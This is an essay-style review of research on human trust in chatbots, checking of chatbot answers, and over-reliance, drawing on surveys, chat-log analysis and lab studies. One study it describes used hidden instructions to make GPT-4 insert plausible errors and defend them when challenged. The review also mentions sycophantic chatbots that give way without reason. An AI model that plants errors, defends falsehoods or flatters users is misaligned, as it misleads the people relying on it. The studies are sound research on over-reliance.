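Lee and colleagues' 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers has the same limitation. They collected more than 900 examples of AI use at work and found that people who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. Over-reliance could explain this, but so could the type of task. A worker who asks a chatbot to reformat a list has good reason to be confident in it and little to think critically about.

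A panel study, which questions the same people at least twice, can do better. Researchers would measure AI use and reflection in September and again in June, then estimate two equations:

- later reflection = a × earlier reflection + b × earlier use
- later use = c × earlier use + d × earlier reflection

If b is negative, then of two students who were equally reflective in September, the heavier AI user tended to be less reflective by June. If d is negative, less reflective students went on to use AI more. Both could be true. Even this design has weaknesses, since a harder timetable might raise AI use first and reduce reflection later. The design would also miss any harm before the first survey, which is a serious problem when many students have used chatbots for years.

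Pew surveys a standing panel whose members answer many questionnaires, but its published trends compare totals from different years. The totals show that trust in AI summaries rose overall, but not whose trust rose or whether the people who saw the summaries most often changed more than the rest.

### Whether people who trust a chatbot check it less

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) tested whether people who trust a chatbot check it less. It surveyed 153 people from technology-oriented online communities, two thirds of whom used chatbots every day. They rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and with a statement that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it.

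Among respondents, 67% agreed that they check the answers and 11% disagreed, while only 37% agreed that they generally trust the answers. When asked what they always verify, 68% chose factual content, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. Only 9% said they rarely verify anything.

The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01, with a plausible range of −0.15 to 0.17. Pyae concludes that checking is a routine, like proofreading, that people do whether or not they trust the system. Some participants described it that way, including one who wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot when it had all the necessary data but always checked the response.

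The result is less reliable than it looks because five participants gave the same answer to all ten rating questions. Someone who ticks 5 throughout appears both very trusting and very careful, which pushes the correlation upwards. Without these five, the correlation was −0.12, with a plausible range of −0.28 to 0.04. Pyae treats this as confirming the original result, but the correlation moved in the direction common sense predicts, with more trusting people being less careful.

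Measuring each attitude with one question also hides links that exist. If 60% of the variation in answers to each question reflects a real difference between people and the rest is noise, a true correlation of −0.3 would show up as:

−0.3 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = −0.18

The survey is therefore compatible with a moderate tendency for trusting people to check less, but it is evidence against a very strong tendency, at least among young, technically minded users.

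Trust in a chatbot and checking its answers could also affect each other in opposite ways. People who trust a chatbot may check it less, which would make the correlation between trust and checking negative. But people who check it and keep finding that it was right should come to trust it more, which would make the correlation positive. The two effects could cancel out, so reverse causation can hide a real effect as well as create the appearance of one.

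### A week of conversations with Claude

Usage records do not depend on what people are willing to admit. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 (a footnote gives the year as 2025). It used a language model to screen each conversation for 11 behaviours that Anthropic considers signs of skilled use, such as clarifying a goal, checking a fact or asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

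In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users gave Claude more direction in these conversations but scrutinised its output less.

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Refining the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
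| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Noticing missing context | −5.2 |

These gaps are small in absolute terms, but their importance depends on how common each behaviour is. A drop of 3.7 percentage points removes more than a third of fact-checking if users check facts in 10% of ordinary conversations, but about a fourteenth if they check facts in 50%.

The lower scrutiny in conversations with artifacts is a little surprising, because those conversations involved more refining over several exchanges, and users who refined their work this way were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. Among conversations with the same amount of refining, the gap in scrutiny would probably be wider.

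One possible reason is that people don't question work that looks finished. This resembles the idea that polished wording makes readers less critical, which experiments have not yet established. Anthropic offers two other explanations that are at least as plausible.

The first is that people use artifacts for different tasks. Suppose users check facts in 12% of conversations about research and 4% of those about design, however polished the output is. If 70% of ordinary conversations are about research but only 25% of those with artifacts are, the rates of checking would be:

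- ordinary conversations: 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 4% = 9.6%
- conversations with artifacts: 0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 4% = 6.0%

The difference is 3.6 points, almost exactly what Anthropic found, although polish has no effect at all in this example.

People also check artifacts outside the chat. A programmer tests code by running it, and an office worker may send a draft to a colleague, but neither check appears in the chat record. Running a program is usually a much better test than asking Claude whether it works, so the record could show the least scrutiny where users check most effectively.

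Anthropic also included only conversations with several exchanges, which left out those in which someone asked one question and stopped. Some of those users will have accepted the answer without thinking about it, and others will have looked it up. This is one reason for caution about the finding that users refined their work in 86% of the conversations. The data also cover a single week and do not follow individual users, so they cannot show whether anyone's scrutiny changed with repeated use.

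### Copying, editing and hesitating

Researchers can get round some of these gaps by planting errors and watching how people respond. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 77 people from two universities worked with a version of GPT-4 in one session of about an hour and a half. They ranked items by their usefulness for survival, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. Hidden instructions made the model include plausible mistakes, such as wrong admission prices, and defend them if anyone objected. Participants could also use a search engine.

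Liu and colleagues used a browser extension to record clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. They scored each person's over-reliance mainly by how many planted errors ended up in their work. Software then sorted 10- to 60-second stretches of activity into groups with similar actions. The researchers looked for groups typical of people with high or low scores and identified five patterns.

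| Behaviour | Task | People who relied too much | People who relied less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trip | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Did so one to three times, and sometimes edited the result |
| Reading first | Summary and trip | No such pattern | Read the task page closely at the start |
| Returning to the chatbot | Ranking | Looked at its answer before each choice | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
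| Editing | Summary | Moved around roughly and pasted long passages | Went to particular places and changed the wording |
| Hesitating | Ranking | Paused for a long time, asked the chatbot, then adopted its answer | No such pattern |

The link with copying is partly built into the measure, because anyone who pastes a whole paragraph of the chatbot's advice also pastes its errors. Reading the task first is more informative, because it happened before the person had seen any errors. One participant who relied less on the chatbot said they already had an idea of what they wanted to say and modified its text to fit.

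The hesitation pattern is based on only nine people, but it is a useful warning against treating any questioning of a chatbot as scrutiny. These people seem to have had doubts, raised them with the chatbot, and come away persuaded. One participant who relied heavily on the chatbot described a strategy of discussing "some controversial points" with it before producing the final list. Anthropic's index could count such an exchange as questioning the model's reasoning, but here the exchange offered little protection because the model had instructions to stand by its mistakes. An ordinary chatbot may back down when challenged, even when it was right, so asking the same source again is a weak check in either case.

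Liu and colleagues' tasks probably encouraged reliance on the chatbot. The researchers set time limits so that people would need it, told them to use it, and warned that they might cut the pay of anyone who did not take part seriously. The five patterns are also the researchers' interpretation of 18 of the 154 groups of actions the software found. The patterns describe how people who missed errors behaved, but they do not show that the same people would have caught more errors by copying less or reading first.

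### Who leaves the chat to check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers against other sources, which chat logs don't show. In a single session, 199 people each answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as the year in which a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited.

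Some people checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on their prior views, especially their trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. It would be more sensible to check selectively. For example, one question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, and the chatbot wrongly answered the *Anopheles* mosquito. A reader could have suspected that answer without looking anything up, because *Anopheles* is a whole group of mosquitoes.

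If checking is mostly a personal habit, the average rate of checking can be misleading. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong, and people each read 20 answers a week and check half of them on average. If everyone checks every second answer, each person has about one unchecked error a week. If half the people check everything and the rest check nothing, people in the first group have no unchecked errors and those in the second have about two each. The average is the same, but the second group never discovers how often the chatbot is wrong.

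Participants who checked answers with another AI were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. This may be because a second AI can directly answer an obscure question that would take several searches to settle. However, participants chose their own sources, and people who think of asking a second AI may be better at finding answers in general.

Participants were also randomly assigned a warm or a neutral version of the chatbot, and those with the warm one agreed more often with its wrong answers. As in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the chatbot was wrong far more often than people had reason to expect, so some of those who never checked its answers may have reasonably relied on past experience.

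Records of ordinary searches give a broader but less detailed picture. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found that people who saw an AI summary in March 2025 were less likely to click through to other websites than people who did not. The two groups may have been searching for different things, but Agarwal and Sen's two-week experiment, which hid the summaries at random, found the same pattern, so the summaries themselves probably reduce clicking. This doesn't necessarily mean that people check claims less, since many people click only because they don't yet have an answer.

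### What people say and what they do

The two kinds of evidence seem to conflict. Two thirds of the frequent users in Pyae's study said they double-check before acting, but when participants in Shaw and Nave's study asked for an answer and got a wrong one, they followed it about four times in five. The table shows how researchers' definitions of scrutiny differ.

| Source | What counted as scrutiny | Period | What it misses |
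|---|---|---|---|
| Pyae | Saying that one double-checks before acting | Usual habits, reported once | Whether people do what they say |
| Anthropic | Checking or questioning within the chat | One week of conversations | Checks made elsewhere, and people who left after one answer |
| Liu and colleagues | Keeping planted errors out of one's work | One session | How people treat tasks that matter to them |
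| Yazan and colleagues | Visiting other websites | One session | Checks from memory or on another device |

Survey answers and usage records conflict partly because they measure different things. For example, a woman who reads 50 chatbot answers a week and looks up only the five she acts on can truthfully say that she double-checks before acting, but her browsing record would show that she checked 10% of the answers. The survey question is more relevant to harm, but it leaves out the other 45 answers, which she may still believe, so the record is more relevant to belief.

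Chat records miss a good deal of the checking people do. Reed (2026), in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*, reports that seven in ten US adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or find out whether it is true. A growing number of those searches show an AI summary at the top of the page, so someone who checks a chatbot's claim on Google may be comparing one AI's answer with another's. This can still be a useful check if the two systems make different mistakes.

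Some people probably also exaggerate how much they check, because checking sounds responsible. "Double-check" could also mean rereading the reply or asking the chatbot if it is sure. Yazan and colleagues tracked browsing because earlier research had relied on people's own reports of whether they used other sources, which gave noisy results.

The findings differ most clearly on trust. Pyae found no reliable link between trust and how much people said they checked, but trust was among the main influences on the checking that Yazan and colleagues observed. Trusting people may overstate how much they check, which could hide a link in Pyae's self-reports. Another possible explanation is that Pyae asked about information people were going to act on, which gives even trusting people a reason to be careful, whereas little depended on the quiz answers in the study by Yazan and colleagues. To separate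 these explanations, researchers could ask people how often they check and then, with their permission, record the same people's browsing for several weeks.

### Whether experience improves scrutiny

Experience could make people more careful by showing them how chatbots fail. Pyae collected 108 accounts of what made people trust or doubt a chatbot, and the most common reasons for doubt were mathematical errors and invented references. One participant had seen a chatbot make mistakes in calculus and now always rechecked its final results or its working. Another distrusted a chatbot when it apologised and gave way without proper reasoning, as sycophantic chatbots do. These participants seem to have learned to doubt particular kinds of answer, which is more useful than general suspicion.

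Yazan and colleagues provide some behavioural support, finding that when the chatbot was wrong, people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to answer correctly. But people may gain this knowledge from a course or the news rather than from experience. Frequent AI users were also harder to persuade in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments.

Choudhuri and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion, that earlier experience with AI did not protect students from disengaging. But they did not quite test this. They split the students into more and less experienced halves and found no significant difference in how strongly use was linked to reflection. With only about 150 students in each half, they could have missed a moderate difference. They also relied on students' own ratings of their experience, and someone can use a chatbot for years without learning which of its answers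 were wrong.

Anthropic plans to compare new users with experienced ones. This comparison could mislead if it includes only people who still use Claude, just as drop-out can distort trials. Suppose 100 people start using a chatbot and 40 of them check its answers carefully. If 20 of those 40 find a serious mistake and leave, the share of careful checkers falls from 40% to 25% (20 of 80). Experienced users would then look less careful than beginners, though nobody had changed. If careless users left after an embarrassing mistake instead, experience would seem to make people more careful.

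Even a real decline in checking could reflect learning, if people stop checking only where they have found that errors are rare and do little harm. Researchers could not distinguish this from people becoming less careful by counting checks alone, so they would also need records of what people asked about and how much depended on the answer.
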